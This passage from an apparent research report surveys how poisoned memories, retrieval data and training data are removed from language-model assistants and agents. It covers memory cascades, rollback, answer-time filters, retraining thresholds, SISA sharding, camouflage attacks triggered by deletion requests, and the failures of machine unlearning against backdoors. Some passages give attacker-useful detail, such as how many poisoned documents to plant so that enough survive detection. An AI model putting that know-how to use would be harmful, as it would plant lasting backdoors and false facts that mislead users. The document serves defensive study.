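Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, call this the cascade update problem. Draw an arrow from each item in memory to everything the system made from it. If $F$ is the set of items now known to be invalid, the cascade is

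$$C(F) = F \cup \{\text{items reachable from } F \text{ by following the arrows}\}$$

Researchers deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six existing memory systems, using records of tool use and long tasks. Afterwards, 69.8–94.3% of the affected items were still usable, and 92.4–99.7% of the recorded actions that followed relied on invalid information. These were ordinary updates, not attacks, but deleting a poisoned note would probably leave derived items behind in the same way.

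Their own method withdraws the whole cascade at once, then rebuilds what it can from valid information. By design, nothing invalid stays usable if the record of arrows is complete. But with 1% of the arrows missing from the record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed usable, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to $1-(1-p)^{19}$, where $p$ is the share of arrows missing, as if finding each item depended on about 19 arrows and losing any one of them hid it.

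Withdrawing everything derived from a deleted source also removes useful work. After deletions, the method restored only 22.4% of the derived items it tried to repair in one dataset and 5.1% in the other, often because an item couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

Few assistants keep a full record of where their saved notes came from. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a language model to infer from the conversation which facts each note depends on. The model sees only part of the memory at a time, so it could miss some of these facts. The wording can also change when an assistant saves a note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which saved notes sometimes stated a user's claim with more confidence than the user had.

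When agents share a memory, they can add to the poisoned entries by saving retrieved material again. *MEMSAD* (2026) simulated 20 agents that sometimes did this. After 30 steps, five poisoned entries had led to 23 more, and the poison had reached every agent. Deleting the original five would have left the other 23 in place.

### Correcting or cleaning a memory

A clerk who notices the false number might tell the assistant the right one. Many memory systems then mark the old note as invalid but keep it, so people can later check what the assistant had stored and when.

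Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five systems stop using a company policy after it is withdrawn. They gave each system a withdrawn policy, such as a rule that one reviewer could approve a software release, along with its replacement. None of the systems handled the withdrawal properly in every case. Some never recorded it, one marked the policy as withdrawn but did not show the mark to the application, and others showed the mark but still returned the old policy.

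Two systems returned both the withdrawn policy and the current one, though one did so only with a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw only the text of the two policies, so they couldn't tell which was valid. Checking the source wouldn't have helped either, because the company had written both policies.

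Asking the agent to clean its own memory works better, but it often removes good notes as well. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents built from 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. They then gave each one the same general clean-up request, which didn't identify the false memory. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they removed it and kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. Among agents with the same memory system, A-MEM, the rate of achieving both ranged from 21% to 93%, so the memory system alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent can be repaired.

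Records of origin give an administrator a more systematic way to choose what to delete. The developers of *memorywire* tested seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 poisoned entries. Let $E$ be a score for how much of the poison the method removed, $U$ for how much useful memory it kept and $R$ for how well it prevented the poison from returning. The overall score is

$$\frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R$$

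Doing nothing makes $E$ zero and wiping the memory makes $U$ zero, so both score zero overall. The best method deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A set of detectors that examined only the content scored 0.036, because they looked for injected commands and leaked secrets, while most of the poison was plausible false statements. No automatic method could remove a command embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source without also destroying good memories. The *memorywire* recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

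In case A, an employee saved the thief's notice to the company's folder, so even the record of origin might list a trusted colleague as the source. To avoid this, the record would have to include the email the file arrived in.

### Expiry dates and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a poisoned note can do harm without anyone having to find it. In the earlier estimate for GhostWriter, a false account number affected about seven monthly payments in a year. If the note expired after three months, the same rates would give

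$$0.98 \times 0.60 \times 3 \approx 1.8$$

The three-month limit doesn't help if the assistant writes a new note after each payment, because each new note restarts the period. The assistant can also lose an expiry date. Chen, Xie and colleagues describe a forged supplier document in which a payment procedure is valid only until June 30. If the assistant saves the payment details without that date, it may still use them to send money in July.

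Rollback restores the whole memory to a snapshot from before the attack. The administrator needs to know when the first poisoned note arrived, but not which later notes came from it. Rollback also erases everything the assistant has learned since the snapshot. If the assistant saves 40 notes a day and the company discovers the attack after 30 days, rollback discards 1,200 notes, perhaps to remove a handful of bad ones. It can also undo security decisions, for example by restoring a permission that the company has since withdrawn.

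Some of the loss can be recovered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, lists replaying events from a safe checkpoint as one way to recover. The assistant would process the month's documents again, leaving out the thief's notice, if the company had kept those documents and a log of what happened.

Rollback is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found it in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and none of the works reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. *MemSecBench*, published the following month, measures how often recovery succeeds but not the resources it requires.

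### Filtering at answer time

While the administrator is still looking for copies, they can run a filter meant to remove poisoned passages or notes before they reach the model. The poison stays in the store, so the filter has to catch it every time it is retrieved. If a filter missed the thief's note 10% of the time, independently for each of twelve monthly payments, the probability of at least one miss would be $1-0.9^{12}$, or about 72%.

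AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against GhostWriter, combines such a filter with the check at saving time described earlier. When the assistant recalls notes, a language model drops any that are irrelevant, give orders, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Without AM-Sentry, the attack succeeded in about 60% of tests across all four models. With the strictest saving rules and this second check, it succeeded on average in under 12% of tests with three of the models and 20% with Llama. The answers remained almost as useful. In the memory design the researchers examined most closely, a score from 0 to 1 for how well answers matched the expected ones fell by 0.01–0.04 with most models.

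Those tests all began with a clean memory and the saving rules already in place, so they don't show how well AM-Sentry would protect a company that installed it after an attack. Only the recall check would act on notes already in memory, and the researchers didn't test that check by itself.

The saving rules may also reject genuine changes. On the strictest setting, a language model gives each possible memory seven scores from 0 (dangerous or useless) to 1. A low score for potential harm leads to immediate rejection. The other six give

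$$F = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{source}}{2} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{consistency} + \text{no orders} + \text{verifiability} + \text{usefulness}}{4}$$

and AM-Sentry rejects anything below 0.4. Suppose the thief's notice passes the first test. It might score 0 for sensitivity because it replaces bank details, 0.3 for coming from a client, 0.5 for contradicting an existing note, 1 for giving no orders, 0 for being unverifiable and 1 for being useful. Then $F$ is 0.34 and AM-Sentry rejects it. A real notice from the supplier would probably get the same scores, so somebody would have to enter the new account number by hand.

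Filters for retrieved documents use similar clues. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rely on the fact that planted texts tend to pack in words from the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, retrieves more passages than it needs and has a small language model answer the question from each one. For a passage $d$, it then computes

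$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{uses in } d \text{ of words close to those in the question or that answer}}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

FilterRAG drops passages whose density reaches a threshold and gives the model the best of the rest. A threshold that is too high lets poison through, and one that is too low removes good passages. A short, genuine page listing a supplier's bank details, for example, could easily have a high density. A second version replaces the hand-set threshold with a classifier trained on density and three other measures, but it needs labelled examples of planted texts.

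Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a simpler filter that flags texts whose embeddings have an unusually large norm (their length as vectors). They set the threshold at the highest norm among 1,000 random clean texts. On Natural Questions, the filter still wrongly flagged 9–28% of clean texts, depending on the attack. It missed 37–88% of the planted texts in attacks that promote a false answer, and all of them in two attacks that make the system refuse to answer. At the 9% rate, if errors were independent, about 38% of answers based on five clean passages would lose at least one passage to the filter.

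A filter can do more harm than good. *MemPoison* tested one that rejected text to which a language model assigned low probability. The filter reduced corrupted answers only from 65% to 59%, and it lowered accuracy without an attack from 90% to 62%. Giving more weight to notes from reliable sources preserved accuracy, but it helped mainly against attacks that needed several notes together, where it reduced corrupted answers from 52% to 13%. It made almost no difference against single false notes.

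### Repairing the supplier's case

If the tests with retrieval and memory switched off point to a planted document, the company could repair case A in the following order. The order matters because a step taken too early can be undone.

1. **Stop payments and block the source.** The finance team stops using the assistant for bank details. The administrator pauses the overnight indexing run and blocks the sender or web address that supplied the notice. A copy of the notice, kept outside any folder that the software indexes, preserves the evidence.
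2. **Delete every copy.** The administrator searches files, emails and the index for the thief's account number, then for pages close in meaning to the notice. Both the original files and their passages have to go.
3. **Check or rebuild the index.** The administrator confirms that searches no longer return the deleted passages. If the database can't delete entries, or the administrator can't tell what it still holds, a rebuild from the cleaned files is safer. The same deletions have to follow any later restoration from a backup.
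4. **Clear saved answers and derived memories.** If the administrator clears the cache while the notice is still retrievable, the next question could fill it with the false answer again. The search also has to cover summaries, plans and the notes of any other agents that used the information.
5. **Ask again.** The administrator asks the clerk's original question and many rewordings of it, and looks at the retrieved passages as well as the answers. A single correct answer doesn't prove that the notice has gone. If 50 randomly chosen wordings retrieve no false passage, up to about 6% of wordings could still do so, at 95% confidence.
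6. **Reverse what people and agents have already done.** The company has to use its logs to find who received the false number and what they did with it.

The last step goes beyond the AI system. A clerk may have copied the thief's account number into the accounting software, which would keep sending money to the thief even if nobody used the assistant again. The bank may be able to recall a recent payment, but older ones are probably lost, and the company still owes the supplier.

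*When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, a system that holds new information in a provisional state and blocks irreversible actions until it has accepted that information. For bank details, a company can get much the same protection by phoning the supplier on a number it already had before paying into a new account.

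## When does retraining remove the poison, and what does it cost?

Suppose the developer in case B finds all of the thief's forged invoices in its training data and deletes them. The model does not change, because the invoices have already affected its weights. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey focused mainly on privacy, calls deletion from the database alone "relatively meaningless".

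Deleting the invoices from the training data affects the model only if the developer trains it again. A model trained from random weights without the invoices can't have learned anything from them. But retraining removes only the poison the developer has found, and for a large model it can cost many millions of dollars.

### How much of the poison the developer has to find

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested how much of the poison a developer has to find for retraining to work. In each of two standard collections, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training pictures (1%) by adding a few white pixels to one corner and labelling the pictures as the attacker's chosen category. A classifier trained on either collection learned the white pixels as a trigger for that category. The researchers then assumed that the developer had found a random subset of the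 poisoned pictures, from 10% to 100% of them, and retrained the classifier without that subset.

Retraining worked when the developer had found all 500 poisoned pictures. Finding 80% of them was not enough, and when the developer had found fewer than that, retraining brought no improvement. The results were similar when the researchers poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the pictures, and when they used medical scans.

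They also tried a manipulation without a trigger, swapping the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures. The more of these bad labels the developer found, the more accurate the retrained classifier became. The white pixels probably behaved differently because no clean picture contradicts them, whereas correctly labelled cats contradict the mislabelled ones. False claims and rare triggers in text differ for the same reason. The false account number in case B may behave more like the swapped labels if the training data also contains the supplier's real details.

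The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in language models suggests a more forgiving limit. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. If an attacker plants 500 and the developer removes half before retraining, the 250 left are enough to recreate the backdoor. If the developer removes 80%, the 100 left are too few. Nobody tested the numbers in between, so it is unclear whether removing 65%, which leaves 175, would be enough.

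More generally, if the attacker plants $N$ documents and the backdoor needs at least $T$, retraining works when the share found, $f$, satisfies

$$f > 1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

If $T$ is between 100 and 250, the developer has to find 50% to 80% of the poisoned documents when there are 500, but 95% to 98% when there are 5,000. An attacker who expects the developer to find 80% can plant 1,250 so that 250 remain. By the earlier estimate for website comments, the attacker would have to try about 950,000 pages instead of 190,000.

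In both studies, finding 80% of 500 poisoned samples leaves 100 undetected, yet the backdoor came back in the image classifiers but not in the language models. Repetition may explain part of the difference. One classifier went through its 50,000 pictures about 41 times during training, so each remaining poisoned picture had about 41 chances to change the weights. The tasks also differ so much that neither study gives a general rule.

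The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the behaviour and the stage of training. Cutting the poison tenfold nearly eliminated the rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent, so an incomplete search may be enough against a backdoor that is hard to teach. It is less likely to be enough in fine-tuning, where about 20 poisoned samples give a 50% success rate by Souly and colleagues' fitted equation. A developer who found and removed 80 out of 100 would still face an attack that works about half the time.

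These calculations assume that the samples the developer misses are typical of the rest. In practice, a search finds the most obvious samples first, and the attacker may have written the others differently. But if the samples share an exact string, such as the false account number, finding one can lead the developer to more. This doesn't work for passages that praise one company over another in many different wordings.

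### Repairing a classifier from a tenth of the poison

Goel and colleagues had more success with selective synaptic dampening, an existing method that changes the weights without retraining. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss on the poisoned samples already found and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that disproportionately affect the poisoned samples. This restored correct answers on pictures that contained the trigger, even when only 10% of the poisoned pictures had been found.

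Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 9 percentage points in one collection and 3 in the other. The method also did nothing to undo the effects of the swapped labels, probably because the damage was spread over many more weights than the damage from the white-pixel poison. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the white-pixel poison as for the other data, which gave the program clear targets. For the swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200.

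Dampening took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining, but its results depended heavily on two settings. The researchers chose the best of 50 combinations each time. At 1.8 minutes each, trying them all would take 90 minutes, longer than retraining a classifier this small. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) describes a faster way to search for the settings when some of the poison is still undiscovered. The new method removed 93.72% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.41% for the original method and 40.68% for full retraining.

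All of these results come from image classifiers with simple manipulations. They show that retraining isn't always the most effective remedy, but they don't show that dampening would work on a language model.

### What a full retraining run costs

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per weight per token: two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradients. For a model with $P$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, the total is

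$$C \approx 6PD$$

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which took about $6 \times 13 \times 10^9 \times 260 \times 10^9$, or $2 \times 10^{22}$, operations. The leading models take far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The newest models may have taken even more, but their developers rarely publish the figures.

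We convert operations to dollars by assuming that one chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. The middle row below uses the model size and token count from the NIST taxonomy's example.

| Model | Operations | Hours on one chip | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 14,000 | $35,000 |
| 520 billion weights, 11 trillion tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 24 million | $60 million |
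| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 350 million | $870 million |

The dollar figures are rough, and a developer that owns its chips would pay less. They also leave out the post-training and safety tests that the developer has to repeat after a new pretraining run. Training involves a lot of randomness, so the new model will also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the poison, and customers may have to adjust products they built around the old model.

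A small company could afford the retraining in the first row to get rid of one false account number. No developer would pay for the retraining in the third row unless the poison did very serious harm. But developers regularly train new models anyway, and leaving the invoices out of the next model's training data adds almost nothing to its cost. Customers go on using the poisoned model until its replacement arrives, so their risk depends on how long that takes and what protects them in the meantime.

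### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. If all the poison came late in the run, the developer could return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat only the rest. This rarely helps when the poisoned documents are spread at random. With $n$ of them, the expected position of the $k$-th, as a share of the whole run, is

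$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 250 poisoned documents, the first should appear about 1/251 of the way through the run, or 0.4%. A checkpoint saved at 1% would have an 8% chance of coming before all of them. Going back to a completely clean checkpoint therefore preserves almost none of the original training.

The developer may not need to go back that far. In Souly and colleagues' larger models, the trigger did nothing until the model had trained on about 100–125 poisoned documents. If 250 are scattered at random through the training data, the 100th should appear about 40% of the way through the run. A developer who returned to that point and finished on clean data would save about 40% of the cost of a full run. The resulting model might resemble those trained on only 100 poisoned documents, in which the attack failed. But the study didn't test this, and a later attack might build on the influence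 the first 100 documents left in the weights.

Developers choose the order of their training data. A developer that trained on its least trusted sources last could undo an attack from those sources with little retraining. But the model would then get little clean training afterward to weaken any poison that nobody had noticed.

Poison that is only in the fine-tuning data is much cheaper to remove, because the developer can start again from the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the 13-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, then by the same rule, repeating this takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or less than three hours on one chip, and costs about $7. The developer also has to repeat any later stages, since they started from poisoned weights, and reinforcement learning can cost far more.

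The developer first has to be sure that the poison isn't already in the pretrained model. Testing that model directly could miss the backdoor, as it could have in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A safer test is to fine-tune the pretrained model on data known to be clean and then look for the backdoor.

### Training on separate shards

A developer that expects to delete data later can organise training so that each document affects only part of the system. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Machine Unlearning*, proposed one such method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Every model answers each question, and the system returns the majority answer. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

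Each shard's data is also divided into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each new slice is added. After a deletion, retraining can start from the checkpoint saved before the affected slice was added.

SISA saves the most when there are few deletions. With $S$ shards and $K$ deleted documents at random positions, the expected share of the data that the developer has to retrain on, ignoring slices, is approximately

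$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

With 20 shards, one poisoned document affects 5% of the shards on average, eight affect 34%, and 60 affect 95%. With 250, the average is over 99.999%, and the chance that even one shard contains none is about 1 in 18,500. Slicing hardly helps either, since some of the 250 documents will almost certainly be in the early slices. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletions as shards.

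In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, SISA made retraining only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. The share of pictures whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

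Random sharding is the wrong choice if the poison is likely to come from particular places. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and left poisoning out of scope, but they tested a version that groups data by how likely its owners are to ask for deletion. This reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A developer worried about poison could instead group documents by source, perhaps with all website comments in one shard. If the 250 documents all arrived as comments, only that shard's model would need retraining. If the attacker also used Wikipedia and expired domains, several shards' models would need it.

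Sharding may also weaken an attack before anyone discovers it. Random sharding gives each of 20 models about 12 or 13 of the 250 documents, far below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. Sharding by source could put all 250 in one model, but the other 19 would outvote it. The vote offers less protection against the false account number in case B. If only one shard mentions the supplier, the other 19 models will have no training data about it, and their answers will differ. The poisoned model's answer could then win with a single vote.

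The method is poorly suited to large language models. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would learn less than one model trained on all of it, and running all twenty for every answer would be expensive. A developer could instead pretrain one model normally and use shards only for fine-tuning, but any poison in the pretrained model would then be in every fine-tuned model. When Bourtoule and colleagues tried something similar with images, using ten shards lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

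### When a deletion request activates the poison

Retraining a model after removing only part of what an attacker planted can activate the attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who plants poison in the training data along with camouflage, a second set of samples that cancels the poison's effect. The trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, a request that privacy laws may entitle contributors to make. If the developer complies and retrains the model, the poison takes effect.

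The simplest version shows how the cancelling works. Suppose a classifier gives picture $x$ a score $f(x)$, the correct label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and the loss is $-y f(x)$. For each poisoned sample $(x, y)$, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. Together they contribute

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

The pair has no effect on training until someone deletes one half of it. Identical pictures with opposite labels are easy to spot, so for neural networks the researchers instead made almost invisible changes to correctly labelled pictures. The gradients from the changed pictures counteracted the poison.

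The goal in each test was to make the classifier mislabel one particular picture. On a set of 50,000 small pictures, the camouflage hid a working attack at least 70% of the time in four of six kinds of network, and about 30% of the time in the other two. With larger pictures, the poison itself worked in only 25–50% of tests. Low rates offer the developer limited protection, because an attacker can rehearse on a private copy and use only a version that works. Di and colleagues point out that the attacker can also choose when the attack takes effect, such as the week before an election, whereas ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the model is released.

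Complete retraining offers no defence, since it removes the camouflage, as the attacker wants. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, list two possible safeguards. The developer can check that the data in a deletion request was in the training set, and it can monitor the model for odd behaviour during the deletion. Checking the data wouldn't stop this attack, because the camouflage was in the training set. Monitoring might stop it if the developer happened to test the picture the attacker had targeted.

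A developer could set off the same attack by accident. If an investigation found the camouflage but missed the poison, removing the camouflage and retraining would create a fault that the old model didn't have. *ReVeil* (2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) extend the idea to backdoors, which stay inactive until a deletion request removes their camouflage. Developers of large language models are less exposed for now, because they can't afford to retrain for individual requests.

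### Copies that the developer can't replace

After retraining, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace the old version for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but other people may have already reposted the files, compressed them to run on smaller machines, or built new models from them. Those copies and new models keep the poison unless their owners remove it.

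The developer can publish a warning, a corrected model and digital fingerprints of the poisoned model's files, so that people can check whether they have a copy. An exact fingerprint won't match a copy that somebody has fine-tuned or compressed. Companies that fine-tuned the old model also have to fine-tune the new one. They can't simply apply the old changes to the new weights, because a model retrained from scratch usually stores what it has learned in a different arrangement.

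For a backdoor, the developer also has to decide whether to publish the trigger. Owners who know it can test their copies and block inputs that contain it. But other people, including those who had nothing to do with the original poisoning, could use it to attack copies that haven't been replaced. The developer can publish the false account number in case B straight away, because it doesn't give attackers a similar advantage. A company that can't replace its model yet can then at least block payments to that account.

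## Can a poisoned model be repaired without retraining it?

The developer in case B may know exactly which forged invoices taught its model the false account number but be unable to afford another pretraining run. It can instead try to repair the existing weights with machine unlearning. Some unlearning methods work well against conspicuous backdoors in small image classifiers, but unlearning is much less reliable against subtler poison and in language models.

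The goal is a model that behaves like one retrained without the poisoned samples. Because training involves randomness, a formal definition has to compare probabilities. Let $U$ be the repaired model and $R$ a model retrained without the chosen samples. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, use a definition that requires, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta$$

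and the same with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, as it is when SISA retrains the affected shards. Approximate unlearning allows small positive values. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other. Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the method meets the definition. Most methods for neural networks have no such proof, so developers have to rely on tests.

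Even exact unlearning removes only the samples the developer has identified. Like retraining, it fails if the developer missed too much of the poison.

### What each method needs

| Method | How it changes the weights | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Makes ordinary updates on clean data, sometimes with random noise added | Clean data |
| Gradient ascent | Makes updates that raise the loss on poisoned samples | The poisoned samples |
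| Resetting layers | Replaces the last few layers with random weights and trains them again | Clean data |
| Damping | Shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the poison | Some poisoned samples and the rest of the training data |
| Realignment | Fine-tunes on examples of correct behaviour | Those examples, ideally including the trigger |

None of these methods strictly requires the defender to know the trigger. But a defender who has the poisoned samples from a backdoor attack usually has the trigger too, because the samples contain it.

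Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training rule. For a poisoned sample $x$, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x)$$

so the model gets worse at predicting what the attacker wanted. Some methods alternate these steps with ordinary training on clean data. SCRUB, one of the best known, also uses the original model as a teacher for the repaired one.

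### Eight methods with all the poison known

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave the defender a large advantage by identifying the poisoned training samples and allowing each unlearning method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. For a leading language model, 10% would still cost millions of dollars.

They tested eight methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, and six or seven of them on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In most tests they had poisoned 1.5% of the training data, which is 750 pictures or 375 reviews. The attacks had different aims:

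- An indiscriminate attack lowered the image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- A targeted attack made the image classifier mislabel particular pictures.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer when a review contained a chosen word, such as "Disney".
- A harmless attack added random noise to samples, so that the researchers could check later for traces of it.

No method matched retraining across these attacks. The clearest partial success was further training on clean data after the indiscriminate attack. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new pictures after ten passes through the data:

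| Repair | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Resetting the last layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

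With 750 poisoned pictures, further training recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Most of the gain came early. Accuracy was 85.86% after four passes and rose only 0.40 points between the eighth and the tenth. Gradient ascent left the classifier no better than guessing among the ten categories.

The same further training usually failed to undo the targeted attack and left traces of the random noise. The classifier stayed accurate on ordinary pictures, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

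Success on one model didn't carry over to the other either. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of the targeted and noise attacks on the image classifier but didn't bring a similar improvement in GPT-2. Resetting layers reduced the traces of noise when GPT-2 had a component that chose between two labels. It failed against the backdoor when GPT-2 had to write its answer as text, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that the reset badly damaged the model's ability to write. Adding noise to the updates worked better with more updates, but these lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about 10%.

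### Why clean data can leave poison behind

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for why a repair can fail. The first is that poisoned samples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary samples would, so a repair with a limited number of updates ends before it has moved the weights back. The second is that the poison moves the weights in directions that training on clean data doesn't correct.

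A small linear model shows how the second could happen. Suppose the model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results, and that its loss is half the squared error. For a sample with features $x$ and correct answer $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = (\theta \cdot x - y)\,x$$

Each update is therefore a multiple of $x$. If the third feature is zero in every clean sample, clean training never changes the third weight. An attacker can set that weight by planting samples in which the third feature is 1, and clean training won't reset it unless it also routinely shrinks all the weights. A rare trigger in text resembles that third feature. In Zhan and colleagues' formula for a clean update, this is the case where the product of the two gradients is zero and the backdoor stays unchanged.

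The researchers checked both explanations on linear and logistic regression, using features computed by ResNet-18. These simple models have a single best set of weights, so the researchers could measure exactly how far and in which direction the poison had moved them. Removing poisoned samples did require a larger shift in the weights than removing random clean ones, and the shift was nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data. Nobody has shown the same in a whole neural network. Clean data can also often correct backdoors to some extent, since many of them faded during ordinary post-training.

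If clean data can't correct the shift, the repair has to use the poisoned samples themselves, but gradient ascent is a crude way to do so. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested it on image classifiers in a study of unlearning in general. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The loss can rise indefinitely, so the method has no built-in stopping point, and different samples need different amounts of ascent. Some runs succeeded, but a developer could identify them only by comparing them with retrained models, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. In one of the better cases, ascent combined with ordinary training made the model forget 0.2% of the data with about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

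They also explain why making a model fail on forgotten samples can be the wrong aim. If the forgotten samples are a random selection of $m$ ordinary ones, a retrained model should do about as well on them as on new data. The probability that the two accuracies differ by at least $t$ is at most

$$2e^{-2mt^2}$$

For 750 pictures, a gap of five percentage points or more has a probability below 5%, so forcing the model to fail on those pictures makes it less like a retrained one. This may be what went wrong in the indiscriminate attack. The poisoned pictures had small alterations but kept their correct labels, so gradient ascent trained the classifier to get recognisable cats and lorries wrong. Gradient ascent is better suited to mislabelled poison, but raising the loss on a wrong label still doesn't train the model to predict the right one.

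### Why a privacy test can miss the failure

Developers often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which estimates whether a sample was in the training data. The usual version classifies a sample as training data if the model's loss on it is low. After perfect unlearning, the test should flag forgotten samples no more often than samples the model never saw.

Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but the test is weak. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set it to flag only 1% of unseen samples, it rarely detected real training samples, even in a model that hadn't been repaired. A good result therefore can't show that a repair has removed those samples' influence.

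Their own test looks for the random noise. Before training, they add a noise vector $\xi$ to each chosen sample and keep a record of it. After the repair, they take the original sample without the noise and compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the sample's features. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the score is

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

If the model has no trace of the noise, these scores average about zero, with a standard deviation of one. A higher average means the noise still affects the model. By this measure, none of the eight methods had fully removed the samples. The test needs only one trained model, whereas other sensitive tests require hundreds. But the noise is harmless, so finding a trace of it doesn't prove that a backdoor in the same model would still work, and a backdoor test is needed as well.

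Privacy tests can also contradict one another. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared several versions of these tests on an image classifier after attempts to make it forget 1,000 pictures of one category. For a method called SalUn, one version indicated that the classifier had forgotten 99.3% of the pictures, and another indicated that it had forgotten none.

### Better results with visible triggers

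*MUBox* also tests unlearning as a remedy for poison, again with all the poisoned samples identified. The researchers put a small patch in the corner of 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and gave them all the same label. Most of the unlearning methods removed the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate, but five did not, including four from a 2023 unlearning competition. One of the five made the classifier put every picture in the attacker's category, and another left the trigger working on about 35% of pictures. The ideal figure is about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures belonged to that category.

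When the researchers poisoned the data by swapping labels between pairs of categories, several methods restored accuracy on new pictures, but the model still gave the poisoned pictures their swapped labels. One method from the competition worked well against swapped labels but failed against the patch, so a developer needs to know the kind of attack before choosing a method.

SCRUB and damping both removed the patch backdoor in *MUBox*, but neither fully removed the poison in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. A visible patch paired with a wrong label teaches the model one simple rule, so the repair only has to remove that rule. Pawelczyk and colleagues used small alterations, some of them computed to exploit the way the model learns. The studies also used different settings and amounts of computation.

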